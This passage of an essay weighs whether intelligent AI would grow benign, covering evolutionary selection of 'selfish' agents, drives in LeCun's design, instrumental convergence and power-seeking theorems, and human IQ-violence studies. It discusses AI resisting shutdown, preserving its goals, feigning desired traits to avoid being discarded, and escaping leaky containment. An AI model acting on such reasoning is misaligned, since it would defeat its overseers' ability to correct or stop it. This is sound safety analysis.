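AI development seems to meet all of them, and Hendrycks expects competition to favour the wrong traits. If one company tells its agent never to break the law and a competitor tells its agent not to get caught breaking it, the competitor's agent can do everything the law-abiding one can and more, so it will tend to make more money. Other companies then copy the competitor or lose business. Hendrycks expects the same process to spread agents that deceive people, gather influence and make themselves hard to switch off. This could happen extremely fast, since an AI generation might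 take minutes, compared with decades for a human one.

Hendrycks calls these traits "selfish" to describe behaviour, not intention. A male lion often kills cubs that another male fathered, which leads their mother to mate with him sooner. Hendrycks cites an estimate that this causes a quarter of all cub deaths. The lion does this without thinking about his genes, and an AI agent could likewise behave selfishly without having anything like selfish thoughts.

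The mathematics behind this is the Price equation, which gives the change in the average level of a trait from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here z is an individual's level of the trait, w is the number of copies it leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The last term, in which E stands for an average, covers changes during copying and is zero if every copy matches its original.

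For example, suppose half of 100 agents cut legal corners (z = 1) and half don't (z = 0). If businesses make three copies of each corner-cutter and one copy of each of the others, w̄ is 2 and the covariance is 0.5. The share of corner-cutters therefore rises by 0.5 / 2 = 0.25, from 50 to 75 percent. If businesses prefer the others by the same margin, the covariance is −0.5 and the share of corner-cutters falls to 25 percent.

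The equation doesn't refer to biology, so Hendrycks is right that it applies to machines. But whether corner-cutting or honest agents become more common depends on who copies them and what those people are looking for, which the equation doesn't specify.

### Domestication

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich build their reply on this point in *The Selfish Machine*. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but note that dog breeding does too. Dogs vary, puppies take after their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. But humans decide which dogs breed. For many breeds, they have chosen meek and obedient animals and have killed, or refused to breed from, those that attacked people, so selection has often produced the opposite of selfishness.

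Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks switches between two meanings of "natural selection". He uses a broad meaning, which includes breeding, to show that AI systems undergo it, but then draws conclusions that follow only from blind selection, in which nobody chooses. AI development also differs from evolution in the wild because companies borrow from one another's designs, and because engineers can replace a whole design at once instead of waiting for small random changes. Boudry and Friederich consider these differences less important than the fact that people choose with some foresight.

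Their case for expecting tame machines holds under certain conditions:

1. **Humans control reproduction.** They decide which systems to copy, release and withdraw. Biologists commonly use this test for domestication, and many regard house cats as only partly domesticated because most cats choose their own mates.
2. **The people in control don't want selfish or aggressive machines.** Some breeders wanted vicious dogs and got them. An army that keeps selecting the most lethal AI has domesticated it in the technical sense, and Boudry and Friederich warn readers not to equate "domesticated" with "safe".
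3. **Competition doesn't override what they want.** Customers, regulators and courts have to make dangerous products unprofitable.
4. **They notice selfish traits and select against them.** Otherwise a little selfishness could build up over many generations.

When the first condition fails completely, an AI population goes feral, like dogs that escape and breed in the wild. Systems would copy themselves without human supervision and compete for computing power and money. If the copies also varied, blind selection would take over. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that the result could be very dangerous. They think it could happen through human error, or because somebody deliberately makes machines compete for survival.

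AI systems could also end domestication by designing their own successors. Boudry and Friederich see no reason why this would favour selfishness, since the systems would be choosing with foresight, probably more than human breeders have. That answers Hendrycks's argument but is not very reassuring, because the systems' choices would depend on what they wanted.

Boudry and Friederich use aviation and nuclear power to examine the condition about competition. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety, regulators insist on it and disasters are expensive. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious failures in the airline's security, and the legal settlements helped to bankrupt it. So a competitive market doesn't have to reward the most ruthless product. However, a regulator of nuclear reactors knows fairly well what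 can go wrong, such as a loss of coolant. Boudry and Friederich admit that general-purpose AI could fail in far more ways, some of which nobody has thought of.

They also admit that developers don't understand the insides of their systems, but people bred crops for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. Occasionally a new potato variety turned out to be poisonous. Discovering problems this way was acceptable with potatoes, but it would be much worse with a system that can act in the world.

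The condition about noticing selfish traits looks like the weakest of the four. Boudry and Friederich themselves quote Darwin's remark that "man can act only on external and visible characters". Hendrycks similarly observes that products can spread by merely appearing useful. Unlike a dog being bred, a capable AI system might work out which traits people are selecting for and pretend to have them.

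Boudry and Friederich answer that a machine which hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. This is a good reply to Hendrycks, whose argument depends on selection creating the trait, but it doesn't help if the trait has another origin. Suppose a model has absorbed some ambition from human text and has learned that developers discard ambitious models. Hiding the ambition would then protect the model from being discarded. Boudry and Friederich accept that catastrophes of this kind are possible but set them aside because natural selection wouldn't be the cause.

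They show that competition among AI systems needn't produce selfish machines, and that Hendrycks is too confident that it will, but not that the conditions for domestication will last. The agents that hacked Hugging Face hadn't gone feral in their sense, which would require the agents to copy themselves unsupervised. But domestication depends on good containment, and LeCun himself defended those agents by saying that their containment was leaky.

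### The drives in LeCun's own design

LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) sketches an AI system modelled loosely on the brain. One part, the Intrinsic Cost module, computes a single number for the machine's "discomfort", and the machine acts to keep that number low over the long run. LeCun suggests that the module could register pain, hunger (for instance a low battery), curiosity, and pleasure at seeing people happy. He compares the module to the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion. This machine would have drives in the ordinary sense because its designers put them there.

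Steven Byrnes, who researches how to give brain-like AI good motives, argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that hunger, pain and curiosity would all give LeCun's machine reasons to want control over people. If it cares about its battery and suspects that humans might not recharge it, it has a reason to secure its own supply. It would therefore need kind drives strong enough to outweigh these. Byrnes argues that nobody knows how to write such drives, and he thinks LeCun has skipped this hard problem.

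LeCun's paper describes drives for kindness in only a few phrases, so Byrnes tries to work out what they would involve. Engineers could record video from the robot's cameras and have people score each frame from 1 to 10 on whether the robot is interacting with humans, whether nearby humans are experiencing joy, whether the robot is in human company, whether anyone is praising it, and whether anyone is in pain. The engineers would combine the scores, with pain counting against the total, and train a neural network to predict the combined score for new frames. They would then freeze the network and put it in the module, where a high score would reduce the machine's discomfort.

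Suppose the machine straps people to beds and puts them on heroin drips, and the people deliriously thank it for keeping the drugs flowing. The scene could get a nearly perfect score, because it has company, interaction, joy and praise, and nobody is in pain.

Byrnes doesn't claim that the machine would necessarily do this, but the example illustrates a more general problem. The network learned from ordinary scenes, so its judgements about very unusual ones may be badly wrong, and a machine that can invent new technology can bring such scenes about. Because the machine always searches for the plan with the least expected discomfort, it will tend to find plans whose discomfort is scored too low. LeCun wants the module to be unchangeable so that the machine can't drift towards bad behaviour, but this would also lock in the designers' mistakes.

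Byrnes says he is guessing at what LeCun had in mind, and LeCun might have a better method. A solution probably exists, since something in most people's brains makes them care about others. The objection applies to the kind of system LeCun hopes to build, not directly to today's language models, which have no such module. But LeCun says language models will never become superintelligent and some other design will. If he is right, the safety of that design depends on drives he has described in a few phrases.

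### Hinton's proposal to build in maternal care

Hinton is much more worried than LeCun, but he too wants to build a drive into AI. He expects any smart AI agent to adopt survival and control as subgoals. In August 2025 he told a conference in Las Vegas that developers should therefore give AI "maternal instincts", as Rogelberg reported in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models* (2025). The only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother. According to Entrepreneur, he also said that he didn't know how to give AI such instincts technically.

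LeCun replied that this was a simplified version of his own plan. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* describes his plan, in which AI systems can act only to achieve the objectives people give them and must obey built-in guardrails. These guardrails include empathy and subservience to humans, as well as specific rules such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. LeCun calls them the AI equivalent of instincts and drives. So Hinton and LeCun both now think that a safe superintelligence would need the right drives. Engineers can quickly test the knife rule, but Byrnes says nobody can specify a drive like empathy.

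Submission and care would also produce different machines. A submissive machine obeys whoever is in charge, even a tyrant. A maternal one might refuse to help the tyrant, but it might also overrule everyone else for their own good. Babies have little control over their mothers. They can get fed by crying, but they can't decide when to go to bed or replace their mother with a better one. A machine that cared for people as a mother does could lack corrigibility, the willingness to let people correct it, change it or shut it down.

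The proposal also conflicts with the argument from human experience. Maternal care is an inherited drive, and a mother keeps it even though she is much more intelligent than her baby. Hinton's proposal depends on this remaining true when the gap in intelligence is vastly larger. If intelligence weakened inherited drives in general, a superintelligent mother might lose interest in her children. Anyone who accepts both the argument and the proposal would have to explain why intelligence weakens aggression and ambition but not maternal care.

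Hinton answered in 2025 that most of these AI mothers wouldn't want to lose the instinct, because they wouldn't want us to die. Dung's footballer has the same kind of reason to keep wanting his team to win. But in October 2026, at a science festival in Tenerife, Hinton questioned whether a protective drive could last in systems that can change their own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*. The doubt is reasonable because a machine might also want other things, as human mothers do, and decide that caring for people interfered with them too much, though a machine that cared only about people would have every reason to protect that care.

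## The view that any capable agent will seek resources and survival

Hinton's expectation that any smart agent will adopt survival and control as subgoals comes from an argument that does not assume evolution or built-in urges. Omohundro (2009) illustrates it in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute lecture from 2008, with a robot that wants only to play chess. He compares the robot to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". The robot can't play if someone switches it off, so it will try to prevent that. It could play more if it had more computers, so it will try to break into other machines and copy itself onto them.

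This robot has no survival instinct, as Zador and LeCun would rightly say, but it protects itself anyway. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with nearly any final goal would have reason to do the same. He adds that a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice which means would serve its goals. On this view, a smarter machine should be better at seeing that power is useful and at getting it, which is the opposite of the effect claimed in the argument from human experience.

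### Bostrom's list and the human drives

Bostrom lists five things that almost any agent would find useful, beginning with survival. He considers the second, keeping one's present goals, even more fundamental than survival, because a program that can copy itself has little reason to preserve any one copy as long as something carries on with the same goal.

The third and fourth items are better thinking and better technology. Neither is always worth the effort. An agent with good advisers may not need to know much itself. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

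The last item is resources, such as energy, matter and computing power. Even a modest goal can use a lot of them. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep using resources to recount them, because each count would make it slightly more certain that there are 32. It would have no reason to stop unless recounting had a downside or it had something better to do.

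Several human drives have a counterpart on this list. Hunger and greed correspond to acquiring resources, and fear corresponds to self-protection. The desire to control other people has a counterpart too, since people can switch a machine off, change its goals or use up what it needs. But a machine might want control without wanting rank. According to Bostrom, much of what people accumulate beyond their needs is for status, mates, friends and influence, and a machine might not care about being admired. Control that nobody noticed would suit it just as well, perhaps better. (Bostrom warns against concluding that its appetite would be modest, because energy and matter are useful for nearly everything.)

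The argument gives much less reason to expect counterparts to sex, anger and display. A program can copy itself without a mate, so it has no use for courtship or jealousy. Losing one's temper mostly wastes effort, and revenge doesn't undo the harm. Omohundro describes one exception, which he credits to Carl Shulman. If rivals can inspect an agent's goals, a sincere wish to retaliate, even when doing so harms the agent itself, may deter them from attacking. Bostrom similarly thinks an agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises and let others verify this, which is a kind of display.

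In general, though, the argument predicts that a machine would take resources carefully and covertly rather than act with impulsive violence. Evidence that intelligent people start fewer fights therefore doesn't count against it.

### An agent with four possible outcomes

Suppose an agent's developers are about to shut it down. If it lets them, the outcome is S. If it stays on, it can choose among three other outcomes, A, B and C. We know nothing about its preferences, so we treat all 24 rankings of the four outcomes as equally likely. S comes first in 6 of them, so the agent prefers to stay on in the other 18, or three cases in four. It needn't value staying on for its own sake. It might want A, for example, and have to be running to get it. If staying on gave it 99 outcomes to choose from instead of three, it would prefer to stay on in 99 cases out of 100.

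Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a general theorem of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They cite Zador and LeCun's essay as an example of the view that fears about power-seeking come from treating machines like humans, and they examined whether the fears have another basis. Their theorem covers an ideal agent in a world with a finite number of states, each of which gives it some reward. They take any assignment of rewards to states and shuffle it in every possible way, just as the 24 rankings put the four outcomes in every possible order.

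For any one state in which the agent could stay forever, ending up elsewhere is optimal under at least half of the shuffles, provided the agent maximises its long-run average reward and has other places to end up. Shutdown is often such a state. In the video game Pac-Man, "game over" is a single final state, while a living Pac-Man can reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's score.

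Turner and colleagues also define the power that an agent has in a state s:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the most reward the agent could collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s at the start, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher the more the agent values later rewards. E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 0.5, the average of one such number. A position from which the agent can choose A, B or C has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three such numbers. Power in this sense is the ability to get whatever one might want, which does not require power over anybody.

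### Objections to the counting

The philosopher David Thorstad raises several objections in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), one of which is that the count depends on how one divides up the outcomes. Suppose developers replace shutdown with "Dreamland", which a machine can never leave and where it can do only harmless things such as counting sheep. If it can count nine kinds of animal there, it has nine outcomes inside Dreamland and three outside. With random preferences, one of the nine ranks first in three cases out of four, so by the same reasoning most agents would choose Dreamland and the danger would be easy to remove.

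If a defender replies that any intelligent agent would see little difference between counting sheep and counting goats, then we can't infer agents' preferences by counting outcomes, and the figure of three in four for staying on has no basis either. Thorstad is right that such figures aren't forecasts, but his objection doesn't affect the simpler point that an agent that wants A has a reason to stay on.

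The figure also assumes random preferences, and training doesn't produce those. Thorstad values helping an old lady cross the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would describe a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Turner and colleagues accept much of this. They note that designers usually try to specify good rewards and that learned behaviour is rarely optimal, and they caution that their results don't prove that superintelligent machines will seek power. However, machines with non-random preferences needn't be safer. Developers reward agents for finishing tasks, and an agent usually has to be running to finish one.

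Thorstad expects systems that learn from human text to understand morality well enough to avoid extreme mistakes. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said it wouldn't and gave sensible moral reasons. The answer shows that the model understood the problem but, like a score on the Defining Issues Test, doesn't show what a system would do if cutting corners helped it with a real task.

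### The costs of seeking power

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow concludes that Bostrom moves too quickly from what would be useful to an agent to what the agent is likely to pursue. Gallow would find it useful to be a billionaire, but he doesn't try to become one because the attempt would take too much of his time and probably fail. If a machine's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would just delay the milk.

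In the four-outcome example, a penalty for resisting shutdown can make the agent resist much less often. If the agent values each outcome at random between 0 and 1, and resisting subtracts 0.25 from the value of the outcome it gets, it resists in about half of all cases instead of three-quarters. With a penalty of 0.5, it resists in about 27 percent. A given penalty deters an agent less when staying on gives it more outcomes to choose from. With a hundred such outcomes and a penalty of 0.25, the agent would still resist in 74 percent of cases.

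Some people expect the drawbacks of seeking power to shrink as intelligence grows. Gallow answers that a drawback is just something an agent doesn't want, and we can't assume we know what a superintelligence doesn't want. This is a good answer for drawbacks such as a dislike of hurting people. But a bank robbery can also be unattractive because it would take months to plan and probably fail, and greater skill reduces both problems whatever the robber wants. Greater intelligence would therefore remove some of the reasons that keep ordinary people from seeking power, but leave the moral ones unchanged.

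Gallow also considers a perfectly rational agent with random desires, which can be about how things happen as well as how they end. Such an agent would lean towards acts with more certain results, keeping its present desires, and options that lead to more choices later. He finds no general tendency to seek survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence.

The four-outcome example illustrates the preference for later choices, which isn't the same as a preference for staying alive. Suppose an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Only one plan begins with the safe option and many begin with roulette, so an agent with random desires would probably play. This is a good reason to doubt that rationality alone makes agents protect themselves. It is less relevant to the machines people build, because few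 customers would pay for one whose goals depended on how many rounds it had played.

Even an agent that seeks power may want only a little. Thorstad hopes to get his salary every month but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. To conclude that machines would disempower humanity, one has to show that they would want power enough, and care little enough about anything else, to do so. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that ideal agents would tend to gather resources to the detriment of others.

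### Goals with limits

Boudry returns to the subject in an essay for Human Progress, where he calls the argument for instrumental convergence "too clever by half". He thinks it treats a machine's goals like those of an evolved animal, which persist in every situation. A chess program doesn't resist being switched off one move before checkmate, because its goal applies only to the current game. Developers can give more advanced systems conditional, time-limited goals, such as doing a task only while running and subject to further instructions, so that being shut down doesn't count as failing.

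The idea of limited goals is sound, and it would remove much of the reason to resist. The chess program is a poor example, though. It considers only moves on the board and has no idea that it has a plug, so its calm doesn't tell us what a machine that knew about its plug would do. (The section "How drive-like behaviour changes as language models become more capable" covers experiments on this.)

Boudry and Omohundro also disagree less than it seems. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) defines drives as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", and Boudry proposes counteracting them with a rule that sets the machine's reward to zero if it resists shutdown. They differ on how hard this is, because Omohundro expects a capable machine to treat such barriers as problems to solve. If its designers made it feel sick at the thought of changing its own code, he says, it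 might build another program to make the changes.

Boudry quotes Pinker's joke that women are a known example of an advanced intelligence that doesn't turn into a ruthless conquistador. In a footnote, Boudry concedes that women still want to survive and won't let others tamper with their goals, which are the first two items on Bostrom's list. An agent can therefore have both without wanting to conquer anyone.

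Despite these objections, a machine has a reason to seek power if its goal extends far into the future, more resources would advance that goal a great deal, and it cares little about the harm it does along the way. Greater intelligence will help it see and act on that reason. A machine could therefore be dangerous without an urge to dominate. No theorem about random goals can establish how many real machines will meet these conditions, because that depends on how people train them.

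### Why an agent would keep its goal

An agent judges any change to its goal by the goal it has now, as with Häggström's paperclip maximiser and Dung's footballer. Omohundro describes an agent that loves books and could be altered by a malicious arsonist into one that burns them. Before the change, it can foresee the fires and consider them terrible, so it will guard against the change. This is a difficulty for the suggestion, drawn from human experience, that a very intelligent machine might think about its goal and decide to give it up.

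Gallow's arithmetic supports this too. Suppose an agent can get one of two prizes, a or b, and will certainly choose a if it changes its desires. It has three possible futures: keep its desires and get a, keep them and get b, or change them and get a. If each future is equally likely to be the one it likes best, it will keep its desires in two cases out of three. Gallow considers the tendency to keep one's desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list.

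Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) disagree in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that means-ends reasoning doesn't forbid giving up a goal, because an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has. This may be right about what counts as irrational, but an agent has to decide whether to give up a goal while it still has that goal, and at that moment the change looks like a bad move. The agent might still lose the goal through an accident or retraining.

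There are exceptions. An agent might delete part of a complicated goal if that part took up a lot of memory and would probably never matter. It might also adopt a new goal to win the trust of others, as in Bostrom's example of the promise-keeper. In both cases the agent changes its goal because this serves the goal it already has, and neither makes the agent likely to become kind.

### What a mind wants to want

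Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book the If Anyone Builds It site accompanies, accept that at least some people grow kinder as they learn and reflect. They don't expect the same of AI, and they explain why by distinguishing what a mind wants from what it wants to want. For instance, a father who shouts at his children may wish he were more patient. Reflecting on his temper may help him understand it and become kinder, because he already wanted to be.

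Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to have preferences about its own preferences as well, but strange ones. Its goals might shift a little as it became smarter, without becoming more like those of a mature human.

Their machine that wants only tiny titanium cubes has no such second layer. Even a brilliant mind can work out how to make cubes, and keep making them, whether or not it finds them interesting. If Anyone Builds It's *Orthogonality* page illustrates this with a person who desperately needs to sell titanium cubes to feed a family. This person wouldn't stop because cubes are dull, unless something else paid as well. In the machine, calculations about how to make cubes control its actions directly, with no further purpose such as feeding a family. It could learn to predict exactly which jokes people will laugh at and still choose whatever produced the most cubes.

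This is convincing about the cube machine, but Yudkowsky and Soares themselves expect real AIs to have a mixture of odd and sometimes competing drives. Humans certainly have such a mixture, and their final goals change. Bostrom gives the example of someone who doesn't particularly like children but decides to have one, expecting to come to love the child for its own sake. He also notes that people sometimes change their goals to make them more consistent, and that an agent could have the final goal of becoming compassionate.

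In a mind like this, the rule that an agent judges every change by its present goals no longer gives a clear answer. If a system wants to be honest and to be liked, caring less about being liked would serve the first goal but harm the second. Its choice would depend partly on which of the two it wished it cared about more.

The direction of any change therefore depends on the preferences that existed before the reflection. Yudkowsky and Soares predict a strange direction because they think current training methods mostly produce strange and unintended preferences. If Marks and colleagues are right that language models learn to simulate human characters, a model's wishes about its own character could be much more familiar. A model that simulated a hot-tempered father might also pick up his wish to be patient. But human writing also contains people who wish they were less compassionate. A young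 officer who is ashamed of his pity may train himself out of it, and greater intelligence would probably help him succeed sooner.

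## Intelligence and violence among humans

More intelligent people are less violent on average, so the argument from human experience starts from a real pattern. The pattern looks stronger or weaker depending on what researchers count as violence. It is harder to tell whether intelligence causes the difference, and whether more intelligent people want to hurt others less or just do so less often.

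In 2026, the psychologist Ángel Romero-Martínez and two colleagues published a review of 131 studies that measured both intelligence and aggression. *People who engage in impulsive violence tend to have lower IQ scores* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 1,860 violent people scored lower than 3,888 non-violent people on both verbal and non-verbal tests. It also reports that in a separate analysis of 33,118 people, the correlations between IQ and aggression were between −0.09 and −0.20. An online forum's summary of the review, *Analysis of the intelligence quotient and its contribution to reactive violence*, gives average IQs of about 95 for the violent group and 103 for the non-violent group, and a correlation of −0.10.

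### An eight-point gap and a tiny correlation

The eight-point IQ gap and the correlation of r = −0.10 come from different sets of data. The gap is more than half a standard deviation, which sounds like a much stronger link than the correlation. It compares people researchers had classed as violent with people who weren't, and it was especially large when the violent people also had a mental or personality disorder. The correlation comes from a larger pool of data and also covers milder things, such as general hostility and poor anger control.

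Part of the mismatch is just arithmetic. The same gap between two groups gives a smaller correlation when one of the groups is rare. If the gap is d standard deviations and a share p of people are violent, the size of the correlation is:

r = d / √(d² + 1/(p(1 − p)))

The gap in the review is 0.57 standard deviations. Nearly a third of the people in that comparison were violent, which makes r about 0.26. In a population where only 3 percent were violent, the same gap would make r about 0.10. Most people in such a population never attack anyone, whatever their IQ, so IQ can't explain much of the variation. (Romero-Martínez and colleagues originally published the gap as 1.86 standard deviations and later corrected it. The original figure would be 28 IQ points, which doesn't fit averages of 95 and 103.)

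With a correlation of r = −0.10, IQ and aggression share 1 percent of their variation. A person with an IQ of 130 is two standard deviations above average, so their predicted level of aggression is 2 × 0.10 = 0.2 standard deviations below average. If aggression followed a bell curve, someone at that level would be more aggressive than 42 percent of people, compared with 50 percent for the average person. Even this small difference may be an overestimate, since the link held only for IQs between 70 and 120, according to the forum summary. Applying the pattern to minds far beyond the human range would therefore mean extrapolating a weak trend that may not hold even for the most intelligent humans.

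### What criminal records show

The pattern is much steeper for serious offences. Several Nordic countries have tested most young men for military service, and researchers can match the scores with criminal records. *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by...* (Frisell, Pawitan and Långström, 2012) covers 700,514 men born in Sweden between 1961 and 1975. Scores ran from 1 to 9, with each step equal to about 7.5 IQ points. In a large subset of full-brother pairs, 6.6 percent of the men had been convicted of violence. Their average score was 3.9, compared with 5.2 for the others, a difference of roughly ten IQ points. By the formula above, this corresponds to a correlation of only about −0.18.

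*Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort* (Joseph Schwartz and colleagues, 2015), a similar study of Finnish men born in 1987, used nine measures of offending from official records and found that offending fell almost in a straight line as intelligence scores rose. The psychologist James Thompson (2015), in *Dull minds and criminal acts*, quotes the study's finding that men in the lowest three of nine score bands were 3.6 times as likely to have a felony conviction by age 21 as men in the highest three. The lowest scorers offended slightly less than those one band up, though, and the decline, which Stewart-Williams describes in *Smarter People Commit Less Crime*, levelled off or even slightly reversed among the highest scorers.

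The differences are larger still in Norway. Galloway and Pudney (2011), in *Initiation into crime*, followed everyone born there from 1977 to 1981 and looked at when the police first charged them with a crime. Men's peak risk of a first charge was 6 to 17 times as high in the lowest ability group as in the highest, depending on the type of crime. The differences were largest for theft and violence and smallest for alcohol and drug offences.

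Stewart-Williams's *Smarter People Are Less Violent* reports a British survey of nearly 7,000 adults in which 16.3 percent of people with IQs in the 70s said they had been violent in the past five years, compared with 2.9 percent of those with IQs in the 120s. The first group was more than five times as likely to report violence, but about 84 percent of it reported none. A ratio this large is compatible with a small correlation, and it can make the link between intelligence and violence seem stronger than it is.

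The size of the difference also depends on a person's circumstances. In 2016, the criminologist Maria Ttofi and colleagues pooled fifteen longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time, to find out whether intelligence protects people against offending. Among people at high risk of offending for other reasons, the odds of avoiding crime were 2.32 times as high for the more intelligent. If half of the less intelligent people in a high-risk group avoided crime, 70 percent of the more intelligent would. Among people at low risk, the odds were only 1.33 times as high, and the data were also consistent with intelligence making no difference.

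A defender of the argument could fairly say that intelligence helps most where the pressure to offend is greatest. The effect of intelligence would then depend on what else is pushing a person towards crime, so an extra IQ point would not make everyone calmer by the same amount.

### Whether smarter offenders escape detection

Criminal records only include people who got caught. If intelligent offenders are better at avoiding arrest, intelligent people may look less violent than they are.

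Moffitt and Silva (1988), in *IQ and delinquency*, tested whether more intelligent delinquents are better at avoiding the police. They compared 13-year-olds in New Zealand who were delinquent and had a police record, who were delinquent but had no record, and who had no history of delinquency. If intelligence helped, the delinquents without a record should have had higher IQs than those with one. The two groups didn't differ significantly, and both had lower IQs than the other children. This is good evidence about teenagers, but it is less informative about adult crimes such as fraud or a planned killing, where skill at covering one's tracks probably matters more.

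Frisell and colleagues suspect detection explains part of the link in their Swedish data. Less intelligent offenders may be easier to identify, lie less well, and fare worse during interrogation and in court.

Galloway and Pudney point out that if the police catch clever thieves half as often as other thieves, police records will make clever people look more honest than they are. The lower risk of being caught would also give clever people more reason to steal, so the true difference in honesty may shrink or even reverse. They still doubt that differences in detection could explain the whole pattern. To explain even the smallest of their ratios, the lowest scorers would have to be six times as likely as the highest scorers to be charged for the same behaviour.

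One study conflicts with the evidence that more intelligent people are less violent. In *Self-Reported Violent Offending Among Subjects with Genius-Level IQ Scores*, Oleson and Chappell (2012) asked 465 people with very high IQs and 756 controls about eight offences that they classed as violent. The high-IQ group reported more offending and more arrests, but fewer convictions. Among the offenders, those with higher IQs also reported more robberies, kidnappings and homicides.

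But the sample was very unusual. *High-IQ Crime* reports that the high-IQ participants came from a society for the top 0.1 percent, elite universities, and British and American prisons. Because some were recruited in prisons, the study can't show how violent highly intelligent people are in general. The controls also had an above-average mean IQ of 115, and the eight offences counted as violent included carrying a concealed weapon and attempting suicide. The combination of more arrests and fewer convictions is more interesting, because we would expect it if clever suspects, or their lawyers, did better in court.

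So differences in who gets caught probably exaggerate the link in criminal records but don't fully explain it. The British survey didn't rely on police data and still found a large difference, although more intelligent people may also be more careful about what they admit to a researcher.

### Whether intelligence is the cause

A poor or chaotic childhood could both lower a child's test scores and make the child more violent. Frisell and colleagues dealt with this by comparing brothers, who usually grow up with the same parents, home and neighbourhood. Two earlier studies had compared siblings and found no significant link between intelligence and offending within families, but they were small, with 105 delinquents in one and 411 children in the other. The Swedish records contained 119,195 pairs of full brothers.

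In Frisell and colleagues' statistical model, the coefficient across unrelated men was −0.19 for each step on the nine-point scale. If a man with an average score had a 5.5 percent chance of a conviction for violence, a man four steps higher, with an IQ of about 130, would have a 0.9 percent chance. Adjusting for family income, single motherhood and home town size barely changed the coefficient. When the researchers compared full brothers, it shrank to −0.10, which would make the higher-scoring man's chance 2.3 percent in the same example.

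Some of that fall comes from errors in the test. Brothers tend to have similar ability, so random error makes up a larger share of the difference between their scores. Frisell and colleagues calculated that error alone would have weakened the coefficient to between −0.17 and −0.14. The rest must come from something brothers share, which Frisell and colleagues suggest could be parenting. Neither test error nor a shared upbringing explains the remaining 60 to 70 percent, roughly, of the link.

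That remainder could be an effect of intelligence, but it could also have other causes. Full brothers differ in about half of the genes that vary between people, and one may be much more impulsive than the other. If impulsiveness made a boy both do worse on tests and hit people more readily, his record would look the same as if low intelligence had made him violent. Frisell and colleagues say their comparison can't rule this out. One brother might also have had a head injury that affected both his reasoning and his temper.

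Huesmann, Eron and Yarmel looked at whether low intelligence or aggression comes first by following more than 600 people for 22 years in *Intellectual functioning and aggression* (1987). Children with lower IQs were more aggressive at an early age, but early IQ did not predict how their aggression changed after they turned eight. Early aggression did predict later intellectual achievement, with aggressive children doing worse as adults than their early IQs would have suggested. The researchers proposed that low intelligence makes a small child more likely to learn aggressive habits, which then get in the way of learning.

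Lynam, Moffitt and Stouthamer-Loeber (1993), in *Explaining the Relation Between IQ and Delinquency*, found no support for delinquency lowering test scores. Their data on 13-year-old boys best fitted low IQ contributing to delinquency. Huesmann, Eron and Yarmel also think low intelligence contributes at the start. The two teams disagree about whether aggression then slows intellectual development, an effect that would be easier to detect in a study that follows people into adulthood.

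If intelligence affects aggression mainly in early childhood, the argument from human experience is weaker, because it depends on a cause that keeps working as a mind becomes more capable. Huesmann, Eron and Yarmel describe something closer to a habit that forms early and then persists, whatever the child's intelligence. Nobody in these studies became much more intelligent, either. The research compares different people, while the argument is about what would happen to one kind of mind as it improved.

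Intelligence could also reduce crime without changing what anyone wants. Galloway and Pudney show this with an economic model in which a teenager decides whether to steal. Stealing brings in money now, but it takes time away from education, and a criminal record lowers later earnings. More able teenagers can expect better jobs, so they have more to lose and usually steal less, even if everyone in the model is equally greedy and equally good at thinking ahead. They are like the version of Ruth, the surgeon, who still wants the top post but has found better ways to get it.

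The model works best for crimes that bring in money and explains much less about violence such as bar fights. To explain that violence, researchers more often point to self-control and consideration of long-term consequences. The section "Why the human pattern arises and whether its causes exist in machines" covers both.

### Impulsive and planned violence

Psychologists distinguish between reactive and proactive aggression. Reactive aggression is impulsive violence in response to provocation, frustration or threat, such as punching a stranger for spilling a drink. Proactive aggression is planned violence used to obtain something, such as killing a business partner for the insurance money.

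Romero-Martínez and colleagues link lower intelligence mainly to reactive aggression. They suggest that someone who has trouble finding words or solving problems has fewer ways to deal with frustration, and so is more likely to lash out. This explanation doesn't imply that intelligent people get angry less often.

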